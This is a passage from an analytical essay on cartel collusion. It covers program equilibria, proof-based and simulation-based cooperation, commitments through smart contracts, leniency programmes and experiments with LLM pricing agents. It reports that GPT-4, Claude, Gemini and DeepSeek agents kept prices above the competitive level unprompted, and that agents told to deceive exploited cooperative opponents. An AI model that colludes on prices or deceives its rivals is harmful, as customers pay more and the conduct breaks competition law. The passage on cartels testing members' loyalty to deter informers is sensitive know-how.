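A "folk theorem" describes all the outcomes a type of game can sustain. In Tennenholtz's version, a program equilibrium can give the players any average payoffs that meet two conditions. The players must be able to produce those payoffs through independent choices, which may be random. Each player must also get at least its threat point, which is the most it can earn when the others try to minimize its earnings. In the two-firm example, each firm's threat point is 0, because a firm can always respond to a price cut by cutting its own price.

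| What A does | What B does | A's average | B's average | Can programs sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price high | Keeps its price high | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Cuts its price 40% of the time | Keeps its price high | 70 | 26 | Yes |
| Cuts its price 80% of the time | Keeps its price high | 90 | 2 | Yes |
| Always cuts its price | Keeps its price high | 100 | −10 | No, B would rather compete |
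| Always cuts its price | Always cuts its price | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both firms submit the same program in each of these arrangements, but the program can assign them different roles. Firm B accepts an average payoff of 2 because submitting any other program would leave it with 0.

When only one firm should act at a time, firms that choose independently earn less than they could. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a player earns 10 by fighting alone, both earn 2 if they both fight, and a player who gives way earns nothing. If they choose independently, the best equal result is about 3.1 each on average. They can average 5 each if their commitments include a jointly controlled lottery. Each could submit a sealed 1 or 2, with one player fighting if the numbers match and the other if they don't. Neither can shift the odds as long as the other picks at random. Bidders who take turns winning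 contracts could use such a lottery to decide whose turn it is.

### Why matching text is fragile

If B's software supplier renames a variable, the two programs no longer match, and both firms cut their prices even though both were willing to cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A firm could keep a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

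This is a smaller problem for a cartel than for strangers, since managers who meet in secret can agree on an exact file. But identical files would be useful evidence for investigators.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues describe a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. In the two-firm example, it would keep the price high only after finding such a proof, so no rival could exploit it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, so the search seems circular and bound to end with both giving up and cutting their prices.

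Both firms keep their prices high because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both firms will keep their prices high". A proof of it would lead each FairBot to keep its price high, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this directly from the text of the two programs, so by the theorem it can also prove the statement, and each program finds the proof and keeps its price high.

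Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that the result still holds if each program considers only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. When they presented the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, around 95% wrongly predicted that the programs would defect.

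A program that looks friendlier can do worse. If two firms each use a program that keeps the price high unless it finds a proof that the rival will cut, both programs cut their prices, because the prediction that they will is also self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other side will. Their representatives could then inspect each other's policies and staff, and sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The document would work only because of the policies each institution already had, and would not be a contract.

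FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot does not, because it also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but a firm using it would undercut a rival that kept its price high unconditionally, and would earn 100.

Proofs work even if the programs are in different languages, but they may be impossible to find if the rival's program is a large neural network (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), programs in a 2013 tournament received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. AI models may do better at reading code. The best model tested in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source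 Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) predicted with up to 88% accuracy whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to programs that see only part of each other.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also simulate its rival's program to predict its action. But the rival's program may do the same, which starts an endless chain of simulations. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by adding a little randomness. With a small probability, say 5%, the program keeps its price high without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the rival would act against it and copies the result. If both firms use this program, the chain is about 20 programs long on average. The last program keeps its price high,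 and all the others copy it. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Because of the random 5%, a program that always cuts its price will face a high-priced rival 5% of the time, so it earns 5 on average. Cutting only occasionally earns more than that, but in the two-firm example it still earns less than never cutting, as long as the random share is below one in six. The program must also be unable to detect whether it is being simulated. Otherwise it could keep its price high in simulations and cut it in the actual market.

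With three firms, each program has to simulate two others. If each simulation has a 5% chance of stopping, it starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end. A program could simulate one rival chosen at random, but the simulation might not show whether that rival was cheating or punishing the third firm for cheating.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation they run. The programs can then sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its threat point, whatever the number of players.

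Without a shared list, players cannot reach some outcomes. In one of their examples, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, but a pirate who tries to steal more will succeed unless both of the others hire a lawyer. The other two simulate the thief separately, so sometimes only one expects a theft and hires a lawyer. A pirate who steals three-quarters of the time therefore gets more than 10 pieces on average. Price-fixing cartels are less exposed to this problem, because a single rival can take away a cheat's profit by cutting its own price.

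### Promises to match prices

Firms can make conditional commitments without software. Kalai and colleagues give the example of shops that advertise they will match any competitor's price. If both firms in the two-firm example do this, a firm that cuts its price no longer wins its rival's customers, because the rival's price falls too. It earns 0 instead of 100, so it has no reason to cut. Earlier research that Kalai and colleagues cite found that such promises can make the monopoly price each seller's best choice whatever the others charge. The advertisements look like fierce competition, but customers who ask for a match unwittingly help enforce the high price.

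The wording of the commitments has to determine what each shop will charge. If two shops each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both promises. Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, a suitable set of well-defined commitments can sustain every feasible outcome that gives both players at least their threat points, even if each player is free not to commit.

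### Revealing a secret on conditions

An honest party may refuse a test because it would expose an unrelated secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how readable decision rules could remove this objection. In its example, country 1 offers to divide a disputed territory with country 2, but doesn't know how strong country 2's army is. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack, so a strong country 2 keeps them out. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it offers too little, and they go to war.

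Suppose each country submits a rule that governs what it reveals and does. Under its rule, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's rule commits country 1 to an acceptable division and to leaving the weak point alone. Disclosure without such conditions sometimes can't prevent the war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional rules of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could expect under punishment.

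Cartels could use the same method to share information that would otherwise tempt members to cheat. In the two-territory example, firm B could tell firm A when B's market was strong, as long as A's rule kept A out of B's territory whatever it learned. Members could then pool their figures to set more profitable prices, and they would have much less reason to keep secrets from one another.

But the rule has to cover every harmful use of the secret, including uses nobody has thought of, and the other side will still know the secret when the rule expires. Sharing a program may also reveal the private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither institutions nor AI systems today are transparent enough, or able to commit firmly enough, to meet their assumptions.

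### Extortion

The power to commit also makes threats more credible. Suppose A moves first and submits a program that cuts A's price unless B adopts the arrangement that gives A 90 and B 2. B can accept and get 2, or refuse and get 0. If A could still back down, B might doubt the threat, because carrying it out would cost A its profit too. But B can read the program and see that A can't back down.

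A cartel could use the same kind of threat against new competitors. A newcomer can often expect established firms to tolerate it, because a price war would cost them more than sharing the market, unless their pricing programs automatically start a price war when someone enters. Verified commitments could therefore help cartels keep out newcomers, a problem that the other three kinds of verification do little to solve. The threat would fail against a newcomer that hadn't read the programs or could afford to lose money, and the cartel would then be stuck in a price war it didn't want.

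### Races to commit first

If the first firm to commit gets most of the profit, both have a reason to hurry. Suppose they commit at the same moment, and each either insists on 90 or accepts whatever the other wants.

| | B accepts | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 2, B earns 90 |
| **A insists** | A earns 90, B earns 2 | A earns 0, B earns 0 |

Firm A does better by insisting unless it is more than 95% sure that B will insist. In the equilibrium where both firms behave alike, each insists about 95% of the time and earns only about 4 on average. Firms that are good at making commitments could therefore end up little better off than if they had competed.

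*Boomerang*, a proposal on an online forum, aims to prevent some races to commit first by adding a mandatory delay before commitments become binding. At the end of the delay, each party would confirm or withdraw its commitment, and could make that decision depend on what the others decided. But everyone would have to accept the delay, and a party that expected to commit first would have little reason to agree.

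Even without threats or races, the firms have to choose among many possible arrangements. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller with a large stack of contracts, who have a deal only if both sign the same one, and expect that in practice conversation would solve the problem. A cartel's members would therefore still need to talk, and their disputes over shares would become disputes over which program to run.

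### Making failed bargains less costly

One response is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that is certain to leave every player better off. Such a change can reduce the damage from a failed bargain without deciding who should win. The certainty depends on assumptions about how players would approach the old and new versions of the game, but it doesn't require knowing which outcome they would have reached.

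*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries that both claim a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or just announce its claim.

- If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.
- If neither does, they share control and get 2 each.
- If both do, they fight and lose 10 each.

The countries could instead commit to playing out the dispute on paper and carrying out the result. A country that prevails on paper still gets 5, but the other gets 2, and sharing is worth 3.2 to each. A clash on paper leads to war only some of the time. The extra value comes partly from agreements that neither country would otherwise risk, such as drawing lots for control of the whole seaway.

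The paper version is designed to keep the same balance between standing firm and giving way, so a country that would have sent its navy should make the same choice on paper. Just making clashes less damaging would not be safe in this sense. If the two firms in the last table improved only the outcome in which both insist, each would have more reason to insist.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study "disarmament", in which players promise not to take certain actions. Others can check such a promise by watching what the players do, so courts or fear of a bad reputation can enforce it without anyone reading a program. Choosing what to give up is hard. Even deciding whether a safe disarmament exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

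These improvements are safe only for the players. When cartel members avoid a price war, customers lose the low prices it would have brought. An extortionist also keeps its advantage, since the method preserves each side's bargaining position.

### Rules that can be changed

A firm can override its pricing software, and a government can repeal a law. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a party may also struggle to prove that the program it has shared governs its behaviour. But an imperfect commitment can still deter cheating. Suppose a firm that tries to override its program has a probability w of succeeding before its rival can respond, and earns nothing if it fails. Cheating then earns 100w on average, so it is no more profitable than honesty as long as w is at most 1/2.

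Rigid rules also reduce the flexibility that helps cartels survive. A program that is fixed for a year can respond to a fall in demand or a new competitor only in ways its designers anticipated.

### Smart contracts

Smart contracts are a practical way to make some commitments hard to reverse. They are programs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly, and they can transfer money automatically. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention them as a technology that could help parties reach better agreements.

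Suppose each firm in the two-firm example pays a deposit into a smart contract, which gives the deposit to the rival if the firm cuts its price. If the contract has perfect data, any deposit above 50 makes cheating unprofitable, even if the firms meet only once. If the contract flags 60% of cheats and 10% of honest firms, the deposit must be at least 50/(0.6 − 0.1), or 100. False alarms do less harm here than when they start price wars, because the money goes to the other firm, and two honest firms will each gain from false alarms about as often as they lose.

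The contract needs reliable data on what the firms charged, so someone still has to verify their conduct or reports. A firm that would collect its rival's deposit also has a reason to fake evidence of cheating. On a public blockchain, a competition authority might be able to read the contract as easily as the members could. Designs that keep a contract's contents private would make it harder for the authority to read, and DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that such designs might help parties share their programs confidentially.

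A smart contract also controls only the deposit, not everything the firm does. A contract that checked only sugar prices would have missed the discounts that Spreckels gave through truckers.

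## Collusion between AI agents that can inspect or recognise one another

The theory of program equilibrium assumes that each program can read all of its rival's code. A firm that uses AI to set prices would probably know much less about a competitor's system. It might know which company supplied the model, or have seen how the system responded to a few price changes. Duclaux and colleagues studied how much information programs need about each other to cooperate.

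### Programs that only partly know each other

In the model, each program receives a list of probabilities instead of its rival's code, with one probability for each program that the other player might have submitted. The list depends on the program that player did submit, so it gives imperfect information about that program. The transparency level is the average share of a program's initial uncertainty about its rival that the list removes. At 0%, every candidate looks equally likely, and at 100%, the program knows exactly which one it faces.

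Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs that play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Two ignore the rival, and of these one always cooperates and the other always defects. Four simulate how the rival would treat other programs. The last two search for proofs of what the rival will do, and one of them is a FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its victim loses 1.

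Each program also has a level of caution. At 80% caution, a program cooperates only if it estimates at least an 80% chance that its rival is one it would choose to cooperate with. In one version of the study, programs confuse rivals that behave alike, and in the other they confuse rivals whose code looks alike.

| Caution | Transparency needed for full cooperation, blurred by behaviour | Transparency needed, blurred by code |
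|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The change at these thresholds is abrupt. In the behaviour version with 80% caution, mutual defection is the only equilibrium at 47% transparency, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 48%. With eight programs, 48% transparency leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice between three equally likely candidates, so programs can cooperate without identifying each other exactly.

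Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even at 100% transparency, so transparency makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. To see which outcome would emerge, the researchers simulated replicator dynamics, in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. At or above the threshold, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Below it, almost all ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycled and cooperated about 20% of the time.

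If pricing software behaved like this, competitors could learn a little more about each other's systems with no effect on prices, then learn slightly more and begin to collude. But the percentages apply only to these eight programs, and they assume one answer to an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be. Under the other answer, programs still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

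Duclaux and colleagues also proved that some kinds of information don't help at all. Suppose firm B can test firm A's program on a set of sample prices, but A can swap it for one that passes the same tests and then undercuts B in the real market. B's program can't respond to the swap because the tests don't detect it. If both firms can make such swaps, the only stable outcomes in which neither firm picks its program at random are those of the ordinary game. In the two-firm example, both would cut their prices.

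### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models play games by writing programs that chose their moves. Two agents, both running the model Kimi K2, played ten matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each ten rounds long. Between matches, each agent saw the code its opponent had just used and wrote a new program. The programs could also read each other's current code during play.

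The researchers told one group of agents only to maximise their score, a second to do so cooperatively and without deception, and a third to deceive the opponent where that would help. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. They and the first group took some advantage of the cooperative agents, but not much. When the researchers simulated replicator dynamics, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, agents told only to maximise their score took over.

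The programs made most use of each other's code in the first match. After that, the agents mainly studied how earlier matches had gone and rewrote their programs in response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs became simpler, and many became versions of tit for tat. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from ordinary repeated play. The main experiments varied the agents' instructions but not their access to code, so they don't show how much difference inspection made.

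Their code-reading test gives better evidence that language models can inspect a rival's program. When the researchers replaced the names in the test's 239 programs with meaningless strings, the best model's accuracy fell only from 88% to 84%, so the renaming that defeats text-matching programs hardly hindered that model. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

### Strategies in plain English

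Glass designed a tournament in which the strategies were short texts in plain English. One player, the dictator, could split an endowment of 60 equally with another player or keep it all. The dictator's strategy could depend on the other player's text. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including a copy of itself. Glass assumed that extra money matters less to a player who already has some, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as they lose by giving one.

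The most successful strategy shares only with players that would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. When two copies of it meet, the strategy's text is consistent with either sharing or taking, as with two players who each promise to match the other. The judging model chose sharing, partly by analogy with tit for tat. Two other models agreed with the judge on 96% and 98% of the 81 decisions.

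Two of the three highest-scoring strategies punished each other, although both share with cooperative players and take from selfish ones. They differ in how they treat players that share with everyone. One takes from these players because their generosity rewards exploiters, while the other takes from anyone who would exploit these players. Members of a cartel could have a similar disagreement about a firm that never responds to price cuts. Reading each other's rules would reveal the disagreement but would not resolve it.

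The tournament leaves out much of what makes collusion difficult, because the judge carries out every strategy as written and nobody can publish one strategy and follow another. Glass's rules banned secret passwords that would let allied strategies recognise each other, but real colluders would be free to use them.

### Pricing agents that cannot read each other

Pricing software can also keep prices high without access to its rivals' code. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated markets in which two sellers used Q-learning, which finds profitable actions by trial and error. Without being told to collude, the programs reached prices above the competitive level and learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Other researchers have argued that such results can arise because the programs stop experimenting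 too soon.

Assad and colleagues (2024) found signs of algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations. In local markets with two competing firms, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Higher margins alone don't show what the software was doing, however.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Q-learning programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models need no special training to set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents run competing firms for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. According to Lee, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level and expressed concern about price wars in their notes. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices rose.

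These agents had not verified anything about each other's honesty. Their prices may have been high because they had learned that price cuts provoke retaliation, or because they ran the same model and so behaved alike. The newest studies help to separate these causes.

### Learned punishment

If fear of retaliation keeps prices high, collusion should weaken when agents care less about the future or see less of what their rivals do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

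| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full price data, one with less | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first four rows fit the theory well. The effect of adding firms is less regular, since three agents raised prices more than two did but took longer to settle. A patient agent here is one instructed to maximise profit over a longer period, so the experiment tested how well the models follow such instructions as well as how they respond to incentives.

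*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that access to rivals' prices matters. The sellers in the study offered identical goods, so the cheapest won every customer. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 periods moved towards competition. The two designs differed in several ways, so the information may not have been the only cause of the difference in prices.

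Lee's results fit the theory less well. Lee had four firms compete for 200 periods, each run by the cheapest available model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents responded to about half of new price cuts. After that, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. A firm that cut its price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period while its rivals kept their prices unchanged.

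Under the formula for verified conduct, a 20% chance of triggering a permanent price war deters only firms with a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.83. A single retaliatory price cut is a much weaker punishment, so prices in these markets may have stayed high mainly because the agents stopped looking for more profitable ones.

### Shared models and shared habits

Lee's experiment also shows how copies of a model can coordinate without a signal. Every Gemini agent started at a price of 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model, so four copies of Gemini always started at the same price. This didn't always help them, because in 4 of 20 all-Gemini markets the price stayed at 3.00, so far above the monopoly level that customers left and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

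Agents running the same model did not always collude successfully. Lee measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits the firms captured. Four Claude agents captured 79% on average and four Gemini agents 72%, but four DeepSeek agents captured only 24%. GPT agents captured nothing, because their prices kept drifting and usually ended up above the monopoly price.

The firms could also collude without running the same model. Two Gemini agents and two Claude agents together captured 92%, more than either model did alone. Mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The market in which each firm ran a different model captured only 2%. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared pairs of agents from the same provider with pairs from different providers in a quantity-setting game, and Lee reports that both kinds of pair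 colluded to a broadly similar degree.

Similarity seems to matter more for some simpler algorithms. Bichler and colleagues tested one, UCB, which learns only from its own profits and so cannot identify a cheat. Two copies kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. When UCB faced a different algorithm, PPO, the figure was 25%. Two copies probably try similar prices at similar times, so each finds that high prices are profitable and seldom discovers what it could gain by undercutting.

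Keppo and colleagues found that a language model paired with a Q-learning program raised prices by only 2–8%. But a large and a small version of the same language model raised them by 21%, almost as much as two of the same size. The larger model led and the smaller one followed.

### What inspection would add

None of these pricing agents could inspect a rival's code or instructions. Inspection would help collusion most in markets where firms meet only once or can't see each other's prices in time to respond, because agents can't deter price cuts there by learning to punish them.

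Where firms compete repeatedly, inspection would also make real threats more effective, because an agent could read that its rival would start a price war instead of provoking one to find out. But inspection would expose empty threats too. A firm that knew how rarely Gemini and Claude agents retaliate in settled markets would have good reason to undercut them. Something like this happened by accident in Lee's mixed markets, where DeepSeek and Claude agents settled a few cents below Gemini and earned more. Inspection could therefore break up collusion that depends on agents not noticing a chance to cheat.

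Knowing only which model a rival uses would give a firm little assurance. Bichler and colleagues found that prices depend on how a firm deploys a model as well as on which model it chooses. The rival could keep the same supplier and secretly rewrite its agent's instructions. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem shows that this kind of hidden swap makes partial transparency useless. The firm would need to verify the agent's instructions and the data it receives, and confirm that the rival actually uses that agent to set its prices.

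Better information about past prices is easier to provide than code and would directly strengthen the punishments that agents learn. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the price increase was 7% when only one agent had full price data and 22% when both did. Firms that wanted their software to collude might therefore gain a good deal from sharing prices, even without sharing code.

### From simulated sellers to firms

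A firm can replace its software, an option the agents in these experiments did not have. In Lee's markets, Gemini tended to pull prices up but earned less than the DeepSeek and Claude agents it competed with. A manager who saw this month after month would probably change the instructions or buy a different product, and prices might then fall. Replicator dynamics model such choices crudely by letting successful programs spread, but a manager can also invent a new program.

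Costs and demand also stayed constant in the simulated markets, and no new competitors could enter, so the simulations left out the problems that end most real cartels. Holding a price at 2.10 for 170 periods in a market that never changes does not show that an agent could renegotiate after a recession.

More capable models could collude more or less than the ones tested. Lee used the cheapest models with minimal reasoning, so they may have missed profitable price cuts that a stronger model would find. A stronger model might also see more clearly why a price war would be costly. Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model, and its agents often explained their high prices as a way to avoid a price war. But Lee warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, so even an agent that published its reasoning would not prove what it was going to do.

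## Verification by authorities: informers, leniency and direct questions

Members of an illegal cartel have to trust each other to keep the price high and to keep quiet. Any of them can go to the authorities with names, dates and documents that investigators would struggle to find alone. Competition authorities encourage this by sparing informers punishment or even paying them. Verifiable honesty could make this less effective by letting members confirm each other's loyalty. But an authority with the same tools might be able to expose a cartel just by asking managers whether they were fixing prices.

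### Fines in the two-firm example

Suppose an authority has probability a of catching the cartel in each period. If it does, it fines each firm 100 and ends the cartel permanently. The firms see each other's conduct perfectly. If one cheats, they compete from the next period on and no longer risk a fine.

An honest member earns 50 − 100a on average in the current period, and the cartel survives into the next with probability 1 − a. Membership is therefore worth

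V = (50 − 100a)/(1 − δ(1 − a))

A firm that cheats earns 100 but still risks the fine in that period, so it expects 100 − 100a. With a δ of 0.7, the two compare as follows.

| Chance of being caught (a) | Value of membership | Value of cheating | Does the cartel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 | 100 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 108 | 90 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 68 | 80 | No |
| 0.3 | 39 | 70 | No |

The cartel fails once *a* exceeds about 15.5%. A loyal member risks the fine in every period, while a cheat risks it only once, so enforcement reduces the value of loyalty faster than the value of cheating. More patient firms can sustain the cartel at a higher *a*, but above about 29% no firm is patient enough.

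If each period is a month, these chances are unrealistically high, since a 10% monthly risk would end a cartel after ten months on average. Real authorities catch cartels less often and can impose larger fines. A 1% chance of a fine of 1,000 costs each firm the same 10 a month on average, but the cartel lasts longer, so membership is worth about 130 instead of 108.

### The race to confess

A leniency programme cancels or reduces the fine of a cartel member that confesses and supplies evidence. The United States has had one since 1978. In 1993 it began offering amnesty even after an investigation had started, but to only one firm per cartel, so a firm that hesitates may lose its chance.

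In the two-firm example, leniency lets a firm cut its price and confess on the same day. The firm pays no fine, so cheating is worth the full 100 whatever the chance of being caught. With a δ of 0.7, the highest chance of being caught at which the cartel remains stable falls from 15.5% to 11.8%.

It's hard to measure how many cartels leniency prevents, because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) therefore looks at when cartels were discovered, using 20 years of American criminal charges against them. Discoveries should jump when leniency begins if it exposes existing cartels, and later fall if it also deters new ones, since there would be fewer left to find. The results were consistent with both effects, but a later fall could also mean that cartels had learned to hide better. A similar study by Brenner found no significant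 increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996.

### Leniency in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe cartels that authorities would miss. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome play competing firms in pairs. Each chose a price from 0 to 12. Each firm earned 100 a period when both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 when both charged 9, the most profitable joint price. If one charged 7 while the other charged 9, it earned 296 and the other earned 20.

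Two players formed a cartel if both agreed to discuss prices. In most versions of the game, the authority had a 10% chance per period of discovering the cartel and fining each player 200. Players could also report the cartel, either secretly before they saw their partner's price or openly afterwards. Under leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing. Under the reward scheme, that player also received the partner's fine.

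| | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in a cartel, average per period | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartel members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price inside cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price overall | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised the average price. Players used the authority to punish cheats. When only their partner had cheated, almost 30% of players reported the cartel, although this cost them 200 as well. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, average cartel prices in the Rome sessions were 3.55 instead of 5.03. Players reported cheats even when they had a new partner every period, so anger seems to explain the reporting better than a plan to protect future profits.

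Leniency more than halved the share of pairs in a cartel compared with fines alone, but the average price was about the same as without any enforcement. About 70% of players who undercut their partner also secretly reported the cartel, and this share rose to over 90% by the last five periods. Betrayed partners rarely colluded again. A player who cheated after a spell of successful collusion later earned about 119 a period, compared with 160 under fines alone. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that players came to expect a long price war after cheating, which made the remaining cartels more stable.

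Only the reward scheme clearly lowered prices. Players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same period they formed, and many had apparently agreed to talk only to trap their partner. No pair of players took turns collecting the reward, though they could have.

Real firms might do better at this, since their managers can discuss more than a price. Fines in the experiment also did not depend on how long a cartel had lasted, unlike fines in most countries. Another experiment, by Hinloopen and Soetevent, found that leniency did reduce prices, but its players stayed in the same groups of three throughout and could not report before prices became public.

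### Fear of the other firm

A firm may confess even if it would rather continue colluding, because it expects its partner to confess. Suppose the authority will never find the two-firm cartel without a confession. With a δ of 0.7, the cartel's future profits are worth about 117 to each firm today. A firm that confesses alone pays nothing, and its silent partner pays the full fine. If both confess, each pays half. With a fine of 100, a firm should keep quiet if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that its partner will keep quiet too. With a fine of 1,000, that chance must be at least 81%.

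In an experiment, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*) found a similar pattern. Under leniency, the size of the fine was the main influence on deterrence, and a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of discovering them itself. The researchers attribute this mainly to distrust.

A reliable lie detector would remove much of that distrust. A firm that knows its partner will keep quiet prefers to keep quiet too, because it then expects 117 instead of nothing. Proof that each firm sincerely intends to keep quiet is enough, since neither gains by changing its mind after the test, whereas a firm that sincerely promised not to cut prices could still gain by cutting them later.

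Loyalty is less useful when the authority may win without a confession. If the fine is 1,000 and an investigation has more than about a 10% chance of convicting them, both firms should confess even if each is certain the other will stay silent. Rewards also make loyalty harder to maintain. An informer that received 15% of its partner's fine of 1,000 would gain 150, more than the 117 it gave up. A firm could therefore sincerely promise to keep quiet and later change its mind.

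Cartel members could also test one another on whether they had spoken to the authorities. An informer could then no longer safely attend meetings to gather evidence, and members who discovered one might rush to confess or destroy their records. But whoever ran the tests would be another witness, as AC-Treuhand's auditors were, and a recording of managers swearing that they had kept to the agreed price would be excellent evidence against them.

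### Paying employees to inform

Companies don't necessarily control who informs on them. In January 2026, American authorities paid their first reward under a programme for people who report antitrust crimes, according to the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. The informant received $1 million for exposing a scheme in online used-vehicle auctions, in which staff at two companies shared confidential bids and agreed on the most either would pay. EBLOCK, which had bought one of the companies and had not promptly stopped the scheme, agreed to a $3.28 million fine.

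Rewards under the programme are 15% to 30% of the money the government collects, if it collects at least $1 million. A senior official warned that companies seeking leniency now have to race their own employees. An employee may get little from the cartel beyond a salary, so the 117 that keeps a firm quiet in the example may not keep its staff quiet.

To be safe, a cartel would have to verify the loyalty of everyone who knew about it. If ten people know and each has a 2% chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 18%. Cheap tests could reduce this risk, but they might also alert employees who had suspected nothing.

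### Who has the better tools

The effect of verification on a cartel depends on who can use it. Suppose that without new tools, the members catch 60% of cheating and raise a false alarm after 10% of honest periods, while the authority has a 10% chance of catching the cartel. The members' tool lets them catch all cheating with no false alarms, and the authority's tool raises its chance of catching the cartel to 30%. In each pair of figures below, the first is the value of membership and the second is the value of cheating.

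| Who has the tool | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 92 against 113: fails | 148 against 138: holds |
| Members only | 108 against 90: holds | 211 against 90: holds |
| Authority only | 36 against 77: fails | 46 against 82: fails |
| Both | 39 against 70: fails | 54 against 70: fails |

The members' tool lets less patient firms sustain a cartel they otherwise could not. For more patient firms, it mainly raises profits. When both sides have tools, the cartel breaks down in this example because the authority's 30% chance of discovering it is high. With a δ of 0.9, perfect internal checks raise the chance of discovery that the cartel can withstand from about 13% to about 25%, so an authority's tool that kept the chance below that level would not break it.

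Cartel members also know where to look. They can test one another as soon as the technology works, while an authority must first decide which of thousands of markets to examine and persuade a court that its methods are lawful. For a time, therefore, only cartel members may be using the technology, even if everyone can buy the same equipment.

### Questions an authority can ask

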